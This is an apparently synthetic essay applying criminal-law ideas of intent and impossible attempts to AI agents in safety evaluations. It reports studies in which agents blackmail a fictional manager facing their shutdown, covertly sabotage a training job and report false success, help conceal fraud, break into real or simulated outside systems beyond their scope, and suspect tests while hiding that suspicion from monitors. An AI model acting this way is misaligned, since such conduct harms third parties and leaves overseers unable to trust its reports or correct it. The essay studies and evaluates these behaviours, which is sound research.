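1. It could have chosen other actions.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own current estimate, the action can foreseeably cause the result.
4. Either it aims at or desires the result, or it had other actions available that, by its own estimate, were foreseeably less likely to cause it.

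An agent that thinks it is entering a real payroll server meets all four conditions for intending to expose people's pay. It could have reported that the figure was missing, it can tell that opening the file exposes people's pay, and it expects that to happen. Even if it wants only one number, it meets the fourth condition because staying off the server was less likely to expose anyone. Breaking the instruction counts as intended for the same reason. An agent that believes the server is a dummy doesn't expect to expose anyone's pay, so it fails the third condition and does not intend the exposure, though it may intend other things.

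Ashton asks whether the last condition is too strong and answers that courts already reason this way. Someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head cannot plausibly deny aiming at harm. But the condition does turn many side effects into aims. Ward and colleagues describe a man who burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car. They say he did not intend to destroy the car, but under Ashton's definition he did. The Model Penal Code treats a person as attempting any result he believes he will produce, so a rule modelled on the Code would need something closer to Ashton's definition. Drawing on the Criminal Attempts Act, Ashton also warns that an unrealistic model of the world would be no defence for an algorithm that sets out on a crime. He suggests that courts may need some equivalent of a psychiatric diagnosis to avoid condemning plans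 too unrealistic to hurt anyone.

Both definitions depend on what the agent expected. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay instead ask when the law has good reason to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They argue that intent in law has always been a tool for allocating responsibility, which is why courts can find that a corporation had intent. They list five factors: the system's autonomy and initiative, its persistence towards a goal, whether it induces people to rely on it, its opacity, and its deployment setting.

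To test for persistence, Gervais and Nay told an agent to build a working web service with a login, then created obstacles, such as removing software it needed or corrupting its settings halfway through. In fifty trials the agent often changed its approach, rarely just repeated a failed step, and never replaced its goal. In some trials it gave up after writing a complete program that the obstacles prevented it from running, which Gervais and Nay compare with the rule that impossibility does not necessarily negate intent. The comparison holds for a lawful, assigned goal. The trials are weaker evidence about a forbidden goal, because an agent may stick to its task out of the same obedience that should have kept it off the payroll server. Gervais and Nay also disclose that an AI coding tool designed and ran the experiments with little human steering.

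On this account, a payroll agent that is refused entry and looks for another way in shows initiative and persistence. A dummy server involves little reliance or deployment, and opacity counts towards intent mainly so that companies do not escape responsibility for systems they cannot explain. None of the five factors concerns whether the agent thought the salaries were real, so they cannot distinguish the deceived agent from the one that recognised the dummy. The factors are for deciding when the people behind a system should bear the consequences of what it does.

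### Whether the law needs an agent's intentions

Some lawyers would disregard the agent's state of mind. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that when an AI system acts, there is no culpable "mind" for criminal intent to attach to. Gervais and Nay also reject attributing criminal intent to the system itself, because punishment requires someone who can be blamed.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, go further and propose that the law should treat AI programs as agents that create risks but have no intentions, at least not as humans do. They argue that where a rule requires an intention, the law should presume that the program intends "the reasonable and foreseeable consequences" of what it does. They also argue that the law should hold the people who design and use the program to objective standards such as reasonable care.

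The presumption is awkward to apply to a dummy server, because entering one doesn't affect anybody's pay. One could ask instead what a reasonable person in the agent's position would have expected, but the result would then depend on how well the testers had built the server. If the dummy is convincing, a reasonable person would expect real salaries to be exposed, so the presumption would condemn even an agent that had seen through it. If the dummy is crude, the presumption would clear an agent that was completely taken in.

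The standard of care works better here. The testers behaved reasonably in using a dummy, and a developer who learns from the test that its agent ignores such instructions has less excuse for giving it access to a live payroll. Ayres and Balkin add that the law usually looks into a defendant's mind to protect human liberty, which an AI program does not have. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the United States Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood the effect of his words, so that other people would not stay silent for fear of making a mistake.

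That removes one reason to care what the agent believed, but even on a theory that gives the agent no intentions, its beliefs matter because they help to predict its conduct. An agent that enters only servers it has recognised as dummies is probably less of a risk to a live payroll than one that also enters servers it thinks are real. A developer that has to take reasonable care needs to know which kind of agent it has.

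### Four hard cases

The table allows only two beliefs, but an agent may be unsure, like Lord Reid's bridegroom who thought his bride's husband might still be alive. Ashton points out that an intended result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will almost certainly miss still intends to kill. Similarly, an agent that wants real salaries and sees a one in ten chance of finding them intends to read them. But an agent that only wants a figure for its report does not care whether the salaries are real, so their being real is a circumstance of its act and not its aim. Under a draft criminal code that the Law Commission published in 1989, which Ashton quotes, a person acts intentionally as to a circumstance "when he hopes or knows that it exists". The Model Penal Code, in a section that Gervais and Nay cite, counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, unless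 the person actually believes the opposite.

On these rules, an agent that thinks the salaries are almost certainly real knows enough to be attempting to expose them. An agent that sees only a slight chance that they are real, and has no wish for them to be, does not. In the wide range between, the agent is knowingly risking the exposure of other people's pay, which is closer to recklessness. Ashton retells an example in which two hunters agree that one of them will shoot whatever comes out of the bushes, and he kills a person. He is guilty only of causing death recklessly, because he was not sure what he was shooting at. If they had agreed that he should shoot even if he recognised a person, he would be guilty of murder. Testers can make the same distinction for an agent by running the task again with the doubt removed. If the agent acts the same way when it is nearly certain that the salaries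 are real, its uncertainty in the original run does little to excuse it.

Another agent never considers whether the server is real. People rarely ask this about their surroundings, and nobody would acquit a pickpocket because he had not consciously concluded that his victim was real. Ashton describes a distinction from contract law between conditions that a person takes for granted in making a plan and conditions that the plan has to allow for. The pickpocket takes it for granted that his victim is real. This is less safe to assume of an AI agent, because its developers may have trained it on many invented settings, and it may have learned to treat them all alike. If it plans in ways that make sense only for real salaries, it is fair to say that it took them for real. If nothing it does depends on whether they are real, Dennett's approach does not settle the question, and the case falls outside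 the table. This should not reassure the developer, since such an agent would presumably enter the live server as well.

Role-play is more difficult, partly because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* notes, AI models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. An actor who stabs a colleague with a rubber knife has not attempted murder, even if the character means to kill, because the actor knows the knife is rubber. Likewise, an agent that plays a resentful payroll clerk and goes into the server as part of the story has not attempted to expose anyone's pay, as long as it believes the server is a prop.

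The comparison is imperfect because an actor has beliefs of his own, which he can state when the play is over. A model may not have beliefs that stay the same when it stops playing the part. If the clerk's beliefs predict what the model does with every tool it has, and nothing in its conduct suggests that it is holding back, then on Dennett's approach the clerk's beliefs are the only ones that matter. A model that would play the clerk just as thoroughly on a live system has made an attempt, even though it was playing a part. It also matters how the model came to play the part. If the testers told it to act out a theft, the disobedience is part of the assigned role, but if it took up the role because the setting read like a story, its original instructions still applied.

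The last agent writes that it is probably in a test and then acts as though it were not. Suppose it notes that the server looks fake, reads the salaries anyway and then hides the fact that it did so. An agent that knows it is in a test also has a reason to hide this, since the testers will mark it down, so the hiding does not prove that the agent disbelieved its own note. Conduct that makes sense only if the salaries are real, such as warning the finance team that one employee's pay has been wrong since March, does count against the note. The jury did not have to believe Shivpuri's claim that he knew the powder was harmless. Similarly, an agent's remark about testing is some evidence of what it believed, but its other conduct can outweigh that evidence.

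### Evidence of what the agent believed

The intentions of current AI models are harder to examine than Ashton expected. Ashton quotes a trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head to see what he intended. Ashton thought that algorithms would be easier, because anyone with access could look at their estimates directly. But Ward and colleagues find it difficult to examine how real systems model the world, and Gervais and Nay write that developers cannot fully explain the systems they train.

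An agent's written reasoning is the closest substitute, and it is often the only direct sign of what the agent took the server to be. It can mislead because the model also writes it for a reader. An agent may act on a suspicion it never mentions, or add a line about testing out of habit. In role-play, the reasoning may be the character's. A demonstration by Ward and colleagues suggests how to use such reasoning. They told OpenAI's GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", told it that the user would say "monkey" first, and asked it to write out its reasoning. The model wrote that it had to get "monkey" first, steered the conversation that way, and moved on to "banana" once the user had said "monkey". The reasoning was good evidence because the model's conduct followed it at each step. Likewise, the payroll agent's note that the salaries are real is stronger evidence if the agent then treats them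 as real.

Testers can check more directly whether an agent believes a server is real by changing the cues. They keep the task and the instruction the same and vary only the signs that the server is real or fake, such as obviously invented names or a payroll that doesn't add up. If the agent enters the crude dummy server but leaves the convincing one alone, it can probably tell them apart, and entering the crude one was not an attempt to interfere with anyone's pay. If it enters both, the case that entering the convincing one was an attempt is much stronger.

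Even so, a change of cue may alter something other than belief. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. They then added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, which they named, and the model refused. Their test, which checks whether conduct changes once the outcome is guaranteed, would imply that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. They offer two better readings. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it saw the name, as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised this all along, and the name shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A line telling the payroll agent that real employees depend on this server is ambiguous in the same way, since it may change what the agent believes or simply remind it of the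 rule. It may also make the agent more suspicious, because real servers seldom carry such notices.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that it is hard to tell a changed belief from induced role-play or from deliberate deception of the testers. It also raises the possibility of measuring whether a model's behaviour changes as the signs of an evaluation become more or less obvious, without settling what the model believes. A developer could use this to judge whether a clean test result is likely to hold in use, but not whether a particular entry was an attempt.

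Researchers can also record the model's internal activity in many settings labelled as real or simulated, train a simple detector to tell the two apart, and apply it to the run in question. The detector could reveal a belief that the agent never wrote down. But the labels record whether a setting was real, not whether the model believed it was, so if some of the simulations fooled the model, the detector would be trained on examples that misstate what the model believed. The detector might also pick up a feature common in simulations, such as odd names, that the model registers but does not use in deciding what to do. One check is to alter the activity that the detector reads and see whether the agent's conduct changes. If the agent enters the server exactly as before, the detector has probably not found the belief on which the agent was acting.

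## What agents do when they take a test to be real

Researchers have given AI agents many chances to misbehave in settings where nothing real was at stake. Most of these experiments measure how often an agent misbehaves, but only a few also try to find out whether it believed the setting was real. An agent's misconduct in such a setting was an impossible attempt only if it believed this.

### Blackmail in an invented company

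The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers as email agents in simulated companies. The agents had access to sensitive data and could send messages without a person checking them. In one scenario, an agent learned that a fictional manager was about to shut it down and was having an extramarital affair.

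Models from several developers resorted to blackmail. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the tested scenarios, and says models often disobeyed explicit instructions not to act harmfully. In another scenario, the agents could cause a person's death. According to Lawfare, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the only model that always accepted its replacement and never attempted homicide.

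Lawfare's article argues that the transcripts leave little doubt that the models acted with a guilty mind. It claims only that the threat of replacement best explains what they did, not that they have experiences or "true" intentions. That explanation is reasonable evidence of purpose, but attempted murder also requires the belief that a real person will die. An agent acting out the plot of a thriller would show the same purpose without that belief.

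The researchers therefore asked Claude whether it thought the scenario was real. According to their account, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Claude resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was an evaluation. If Claude's answers were sincere, its threats in the first group were impossible attempts at blackmail, while those in the second were not attempts, because Claude thought there was nobody to threaten.

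### Why an intervention shows more than a split

The researchers suggest that models "seem to behave worse when they think nobody's watching". The difference between the two groups of runs is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because Claude's own answers determined which group each run fell into, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

Suppose testers run the payroll case a hundred times. In fifty runs the agent says that the server is real, and it enters in twenty of them (40%). In the other fifty it says that the server is a dummy, and it enters in five (10%). If the belief causes the difference, a more convincing dummy that fooled the agent every time would raise the total from 25 entries to 40. But the agent may read its materials more closely in some runs, and so notice both the odd names on the staff list and the instruction to stay off the server. Close reading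 would then explain both the suspicion and the obedience. A more convincing dummy would remove only the suspicion, and the total would stay at 25.

The answers may also be unreliable. An agent that has already decided to hold back may say it is in a test because that is an easy explanation. Asking the question could affect the agent's conduct by suggesting that it might be in a test.

An intervention avoids the sorting problem because the testers, not the agent, decide which runs look real. They might assign the convincing dummy and the crude one at random, or delete a remark about testing from the agent's written reasoning and let it continue from there. The two groups are otherwise alike, so any large difference in conduct comes from the change. The testers still have to check that the change altered the agent's belief.

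A follow-up experiment in *VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why that check is needed. The researchers had models act out crimes in a simulation, then showed each model the log of its actions and questioned it. In some versions they told the model that a user had acted on its plans in the real world, and in the strongest version they also claimed to have complete records. These claims did change what DeepSeek-R1 said it believed. It never rated the story credible when it hadn't been told it, but did so in 41.8% of runs with the plain claim and 94.5% with the strongest.

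Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted differently. It almost never rated the story credible, yet the share of runs in which it acknowledged the logged actions fell from 87.5% to about 16% under the strongest claim. It may have been cautious about a question that sounded like an accusation, or it may have half believed the story without saying so. Someone who measured only its acknowledgments could have wrongly concluded that it had come to think the crimes were real. The experiment tested what models admit afterwards, so it cannot show what they would have done if they had believed the story beforehand.

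### Sabotage in an invented laboratory

A year later, some of the same researchers published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The paper notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the original blackmail, and describes new failures in simulated workplaces. The researchers found these failures by inventing scenarios, running them with an AI auditor that simulates the workplace, and reading the transcripts. They then ran every model 20 times on each scenario and had GPT-5.5 classify the results.

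In one scenario, the agent is the main research assistant on a fictional project at an AI company. According to its instructions, it has worked there for two months and has become the team's technical lead in practice. It reads in old messages that the team plans to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, that the agent has objected on the model's behalf, and that the project lead has declared the decision final and restricted the agent's right to post. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the team would restart the job if it were cancelled, so it would have to "intervene subtly". It secretly changed the job so that the planned removal had no effect, then reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions.

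Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the job in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 of them covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, although many of them stopped or changed the job and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did this in 13 runs and Grok 4.3 in three. Twenty runs per model can show that a behaviour recurs but give only a rough estimate of its rate. By the statistical interval that Lynch and colleagues use, a model with 11 covert runs in 20 could have a true rate of about 34% to 74%, and a model with none could have a rate as high as 16%.

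The project lead was fictional, so Gemini's false report was an attempt to deceive someone who did not exist, provided Gemini believed she was real. That is doubtful in many of the 20 runs, because Gemini said in 12 of them that the scenario might be an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the job in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. These rates are similar, unlike Claude's in the blackmail study, and there are too few runs to show a difference in either direction.

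The four covert runs in which the agent never said it suspected a test are the best candidates for impossible attempts, though an agent may suspect a test without saying so. Lynch and colleagues warn that models may behave differently if they recognise an evaluation, citing work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. They chose their main examples from transcripts in which the model voiced no suspicion, but say this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of it. They also find it striking that the only model that repeatedly sabotaged the job in secret was the one that most often suspected a test, and they cannot rule out that both happened because it recognised the scenario as artificial.

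In another scenario, the question is whether the agent recognised a crime at all. A fictional founder who is closing his company asks GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they will get back. The files show a suspicious $35,000 payment to the founder and a lawyer's note forbidding any notice until she approves the figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notices, left the payment out of a reply to a worried investor, and deleted the line recording it when the founder called that line outdated. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board minutes to show approval.

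GPT-5.5 never wrote in that run that it was helping to conceal fraud. If it did not realise this, it did not attempt fraud, even if it thought the investors were real, because it believed the figure it was passing on was honest. In a neighbouring run it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. Lynch and colleagues describe the first run as harmful compliance, because the agent did what its user asked.

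*Agentic Misalignment* was mainly about agents that turn against their company. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), all but two of the corporate scenarios in tests that Apollo and OpenAI ran in 2025 also examined whether a model would deceive or break the law against its company's instructions. *I must delete the evidence* instead examines what agents do when the company's interest conflicts with the law, and reports that some explicitly cover up fraud and violent crime. A red line limited to disobedience would miss such conduct, since the agent may be following its instructions.

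### How often models suspect a test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests of whether an agent respects limits. OpenAI ran the tests without the extra safeguards that protect its products. Where OpenAI specifies the reasoning effort, the table gives results at the highest level.

| What the agent meets in the test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
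|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just refused its action and told it not to try anything similar | Trying again or getting round the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or a denial of access blocks its task | Looking for a way round the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard task, with a planted service outside its assignment that holds an answer | Attacking the planted service | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board that urges it to act improperly | Following the board's instructions | 52% | 0% |

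The planted service most resembles the payroll case, except that nobody told the agent to stay away from it. Attacking it is therefore weaker evidence of disobedience than entering a server that the agent's instructions put off limits. OpenAI still expects a well-aligned model to know that such an attack is inappropriate. If the agent took the service to be real, the attack could still be an attempt to interfere with somebody's system.

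OpenAI does not treat the zero as proof that Astra would respect every boundary. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, is more sceptical. Transformer quotes his view that such sharp falls are a sign of "whack-a-mole", in which a developer suppresses particular behaviours but not their underlying cause. OpenAI says that its training penalises cheating in general but included no exercises built to match the planted-service test. It also says that it designed the tests of refusals and warnings after Astra had finished training. If so, Astra did not practise on these tests, but it may still have recognised them as tests.

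OpenAI measures this by looking for "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It warns that such reasoning can mislead testers, because good conduct may not reflect how the model would behave elsewhere, and careless conduct may come from a mistaken belief that it is "only in a toy environment". In the planted-service test, Astra reasoned largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible, while Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built. Sol's 55.4% may therefore include attacks on a service it had recognised as bait rather than one it believed was real.

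A narrower category, oversight gaming, covers cases where the model appears to act on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. OpenAI has another model read the reasoning and judge whether the suspicion led to the conduct, but acknowledges that this judgment does not establish causation. The blackmail split has the same weakness. If an agent writes that it suspects a trap and then holds back, an observer cannot know whether it would have held back anyway.

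Apollo Research also tested Astra before its release. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting of reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the first of these settings. In a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct gave little evidence either way, because Astra often suspected a test and the testing period was short.

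As a control, Apollo ran this task another 20,000 times with a prompt explaining that inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. At the earlier rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false data, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. This suggests that at least some of the falsifying depended on the consequences Astra expected. The control was not designed to change whether Astra thought the project was real.

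Voiced suspicion is also becoming a less reliable measure. OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra may also leave out suspicions that it is being tested, so the figures for voiced awareness are better read as a minimum for how often it suspected a test.

### Astra's attacks on simulated outsiders

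The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulation based on recent incidents in which AI models had attacked real software projects. AISI gave Astra a difficult security exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news article, reports that Astra received a summary of the failed attempts. There was no real network, and other AI models generated the response to everything Astra did.

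AISI published its findings on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra invented identities to deceive the software's developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. For these tests, AISI turned off the filters that OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

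OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, contains an earlier set of AISI results that should not be combined with these. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not say whether the internet was in bounds, and in two of 500 when AISI made the prohibition more explicit. The simulation was equally artificial in both versions, so Astra's suspicion that everything was fake cannot fully explain the attacks. Astra may have made many of the attacks in the first version because it took the lack of an explicit rule as permission.

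The two remaining runs are better evidence of disobedience, because the wording left Astra much less room to misunderstand. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified its attacks by saying they were not dangerous or not forbidden. An agent that thinks an attack is not forbidden has misread its instructions, but one that thinks it is not dangerous may have concluded that the targets were simulated, or may have underestimated the harm to real people.

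Astra asked for permission first in 81% of cases, according to the system card, while neither older model ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. An honest mistake about permission partly excuses going outside the scope of the exercise. It is a weaker excuse for attacking outsiders, because testers cannot give permission on behalf of developers who do not work for them. If Astra thought those developers were real, it was trying to deceive and harm people who had not consented.

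The main uncertainty is whether Astra thought the test was real. It frequently considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. AISI says that if Astra attacks only when it correctly reasons that the targets are simulated, the results are notably weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. But AISI also notes that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went out of bounds. So a model's statement that its targets are fake does not show that it would leave real ones alone.

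The headline rate doesn't show how often Astra attacked when it thought the simulation was real. If Astra took the simulation for real in half the runs, a total of 29.2% could mean that it attacked in 58.4% of those runs and in none of the others. It could equally mean the reverse, in which case there would have been no impossible attempts. The first possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the blackmail study, Claude misbehaved far more often when it said the scenario was real. AISI is running further experiments on how Astra's suspicion affects its actions.

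### Agents that play criminals

In some studies the agent commits crimes because the researchers assign it the role of a criminal. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang and colleagues gave eight models 40 criminal tasks, including theft, kidnapping and smuggling, in settings such as a restaurant, a prison and a ship. Each model controlled a team of up to four characters, while other AI models decided whether its actions succeeded and how guards and bystanders responded. Every model attempted every task three times, for a total of 960 runs. The researchers told the models in the prompts that they were in a sandbox simulation.

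On average, the models' individual moves had a 73% to 88% chance of at least partial success. Their rate of completing the whole crime varied much more, from 14.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 70.8% for Doubao-1.6. These figures show that models can plan a crime over many steps. The runs contain no attempts in the sense used here, because the researchers assigned the criminal purpose and told the models that the world was invented. Tang and colleagues say that the study does not test whether models would form malicious intentions on their own.

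They do report that in 133 of the 960 runs (13.9%), a model used more force against people or did more damage to property than its task needed. The rate was 5.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 18.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, although the two models' moves succeeded about equally often. The researchers conclude that ability and propensity need to be measured separately. Even so, the extra violence is a tendency within a game, and a person who needlessly shoots a guard in a video game has not tried to kill anyone. The finding is a reason to test the same models in settings that they take to be real.

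Simulated societies raise a similar difficulty. Euronews' *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* (2026) describes Emergence World, in which the American company Emergence AI ran five simulated worlds, each with ten agents, for just over two weeks without human interference. One world mixed models from different developers. Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) reports that Claude's society was the safest, while Grok's recorded 180 crimes and died out within four days.

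To count one of those crimes as an attempted theft, we would need evidence that the agent believed its victim was a person with real property, and a tally of crimes does not provide it. A theft would be a real breach of an instruction only if the researchers had told the agents to obey the world's rules. Five worlds are also a small sample for comparing models. The ten agents in a world react to one another, so 180 crimes may have come from one early quarrel that spread, and another run of the same world might go differently.

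Some tests tell models to misbehave in order to measure their skill. AISI also built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and told models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because the models were told to attack, their successes don't measure willingness to break a rule. Greater skill does not always come with worse conduct, since Sol attacked OpenAI's planted service in more than half of its runs and Astra never did.

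### Whether the scenarios are too contrived

Several researchers at AISI criticised this kind of work before the institute tested Astra. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) examine claims that AI models scheme, or covertly and strategically pursue goals their makers do not want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those projects produced remarkable stories, such as that of a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace filmed and counted every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it.

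Summerfield and colleagues think test scenarios can prompt models in the same way. The blackmail study's researchers admitted in their supplementary materials that the story had closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. In their own account, quoted by thezvi, they had to keep adding details, such as a chief executive who could not be reached and an imminent deadline, until blackmail looked like the only option. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic said it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives.

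A second criticism is that some studies lack controls. If a model has two conflicting goals and sometimes follows the wrong one, researchers may describe this as resisting shutdown or defying its makers. Summerfield and colleagues propose repeating such a test with a harmless story, in which the model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent, the alarming story made no difference to its behavior. They also object that researchers studying models that cheated at chess counted unexpected moves as hacks, although an unexpected move may simply be a bad one.

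Critics add that a model can play many characters, much as an actor can play a gangster without being one, and that the performance does not predict what either will do elsewhere. This objection is strong if the agent knows it is performing, as the models in *VirtualCrime* did, but weaker if the agent takes the setting for real. The criticism that a scenario is contrived therefore depends partly on whether the agent suspects a test, which is more likely when the plot is implausible.

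Criminal law also relies on contrived situations. The police supplied Henley's gold chains, and Pennsylvania's highest court still sent him to trial for attempt. But counting the people who buy chains from a police informant would reveal little about how much stolen jewellery is sold in a city. Similarly, an artificial scenario can show that a particular agent made an attempt, but not how often agents will make one in ordinary work.

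Lynch and colleagues largely accept this limit. They describe their cases as early warning signs and advise caution about the rates, because they searched for failures and adapted the scenarios to some of the models. They tuned the laboratory scenario especially against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody searched as hard for its weaknesses. Their results do answer part of the criticism. All twelve models faced the same pressure in the same story, and ten never sabotaged the job covertly. The story did not force sabotage, since a model could always refuse openly or complain to the team.

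AISI's test of Astra meets some of the other objections. It recreated the circumstances of real incidents in which models under test had reached outside systems, and it reported rates for several models instead of a few striking transcripts. It also compared two versions of the instructions and published the much lower figure that one of them produced. The objection about artificiality still applies, because AI models improvised the outside world and Astra sometimes noticed their mistakes.

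The least contrived test in the system card used 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI employees had previously given to AI agents. OpenAI kept each conversation as it was and had Astra and Sol produce the next turn, while an AI model simulated the results of their actions. A monitor marked 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) as serious misconduct, meaning conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, while investigating duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages without asking.

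These rates are hundreds of times lower than those in the adversarial scenarios, which supports the view that contrived tests exaggerate how common misconduct is. The contrived scenarios could still have found a real problem, because few of the 54,218 ordinary tasks may have presented an agent with both a hard obstacle and an easy forbidden route. The tasks also looked more natural to the models than most tests do, although Astra still voiced awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This comparison again sorts tasks by voiced suspicion, so it cannot account for suspicion that neither model voiced.

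## When agents mistake real systems for simulated ones

An agent that mistakes a real server for a simulated one makes the opposite mistake from an agent in an impossible attempt. It can expose people's pay without meaning to, because it thinks there is nobody to harm. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had left a test and entered Hugging Face's real systems. Anthropic responded by searching its own test records for similar cases.

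### Six runs against real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model got into another organisation's real systems. Four of the six runs affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

In all six runs, the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, an exercise that human security professionals also do. Anthropic told each model in the prompt that the setting was a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where the model could look. But Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the machines were online. Anthropic had therefore given the models a false belief, and a realistic target was not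 clear evidence against it, because testers often make simulated targets look real.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, could not reach its assigned fictional target and found a real company with almost the same name. It attacked that company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

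Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish harmful software on a public site, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". Then it decided that the internet was simulated. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for its connections, and it thought a clock showing 2026 proved that the setting was staged. The software stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, which Mythos 5 took for scripted characters. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company that it had not set out to attack.

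The third was an unreleased research model. When it could no longer reach its target, it looked elsewhere and broke into a company's application. For most of the run, it treated everything it found as simulated. Then it noticed that the system was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

### What Anthropic first concluded and later withdrew

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Only the newest model recognised a real target and stopped unprompted. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and that it would need more testing to be confident.

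Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew much of this in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up the task, but a fault in the test prevented this, and it went on to attack outsiders.

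Much of the new evidence came from replays, in which the researchers took the record of a run up to a chosen point, changed something in it, and let the model continue many times with simulated responses. When they replayed the research model from the moment it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic does not know whether the model would have stopped later. If it had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the reasoning that kept it going once would always keep it going, it might never have stopped. Either way, the July comparison gave too much weight to one fortunate run.

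The replays of Mythos 5 cast doubt on its excuse that it mistook real systems for simulated ones. When fresh copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence from the run separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. The researchers then strengthened the signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

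Mythos 5 went ahead whenever it was less than certain that the target was real. Its response to the flat statement that the target was real shows that its beliefs had some influence. But making it unsure did not hold it back, so it was not acting only because it was sure that nothing was real.

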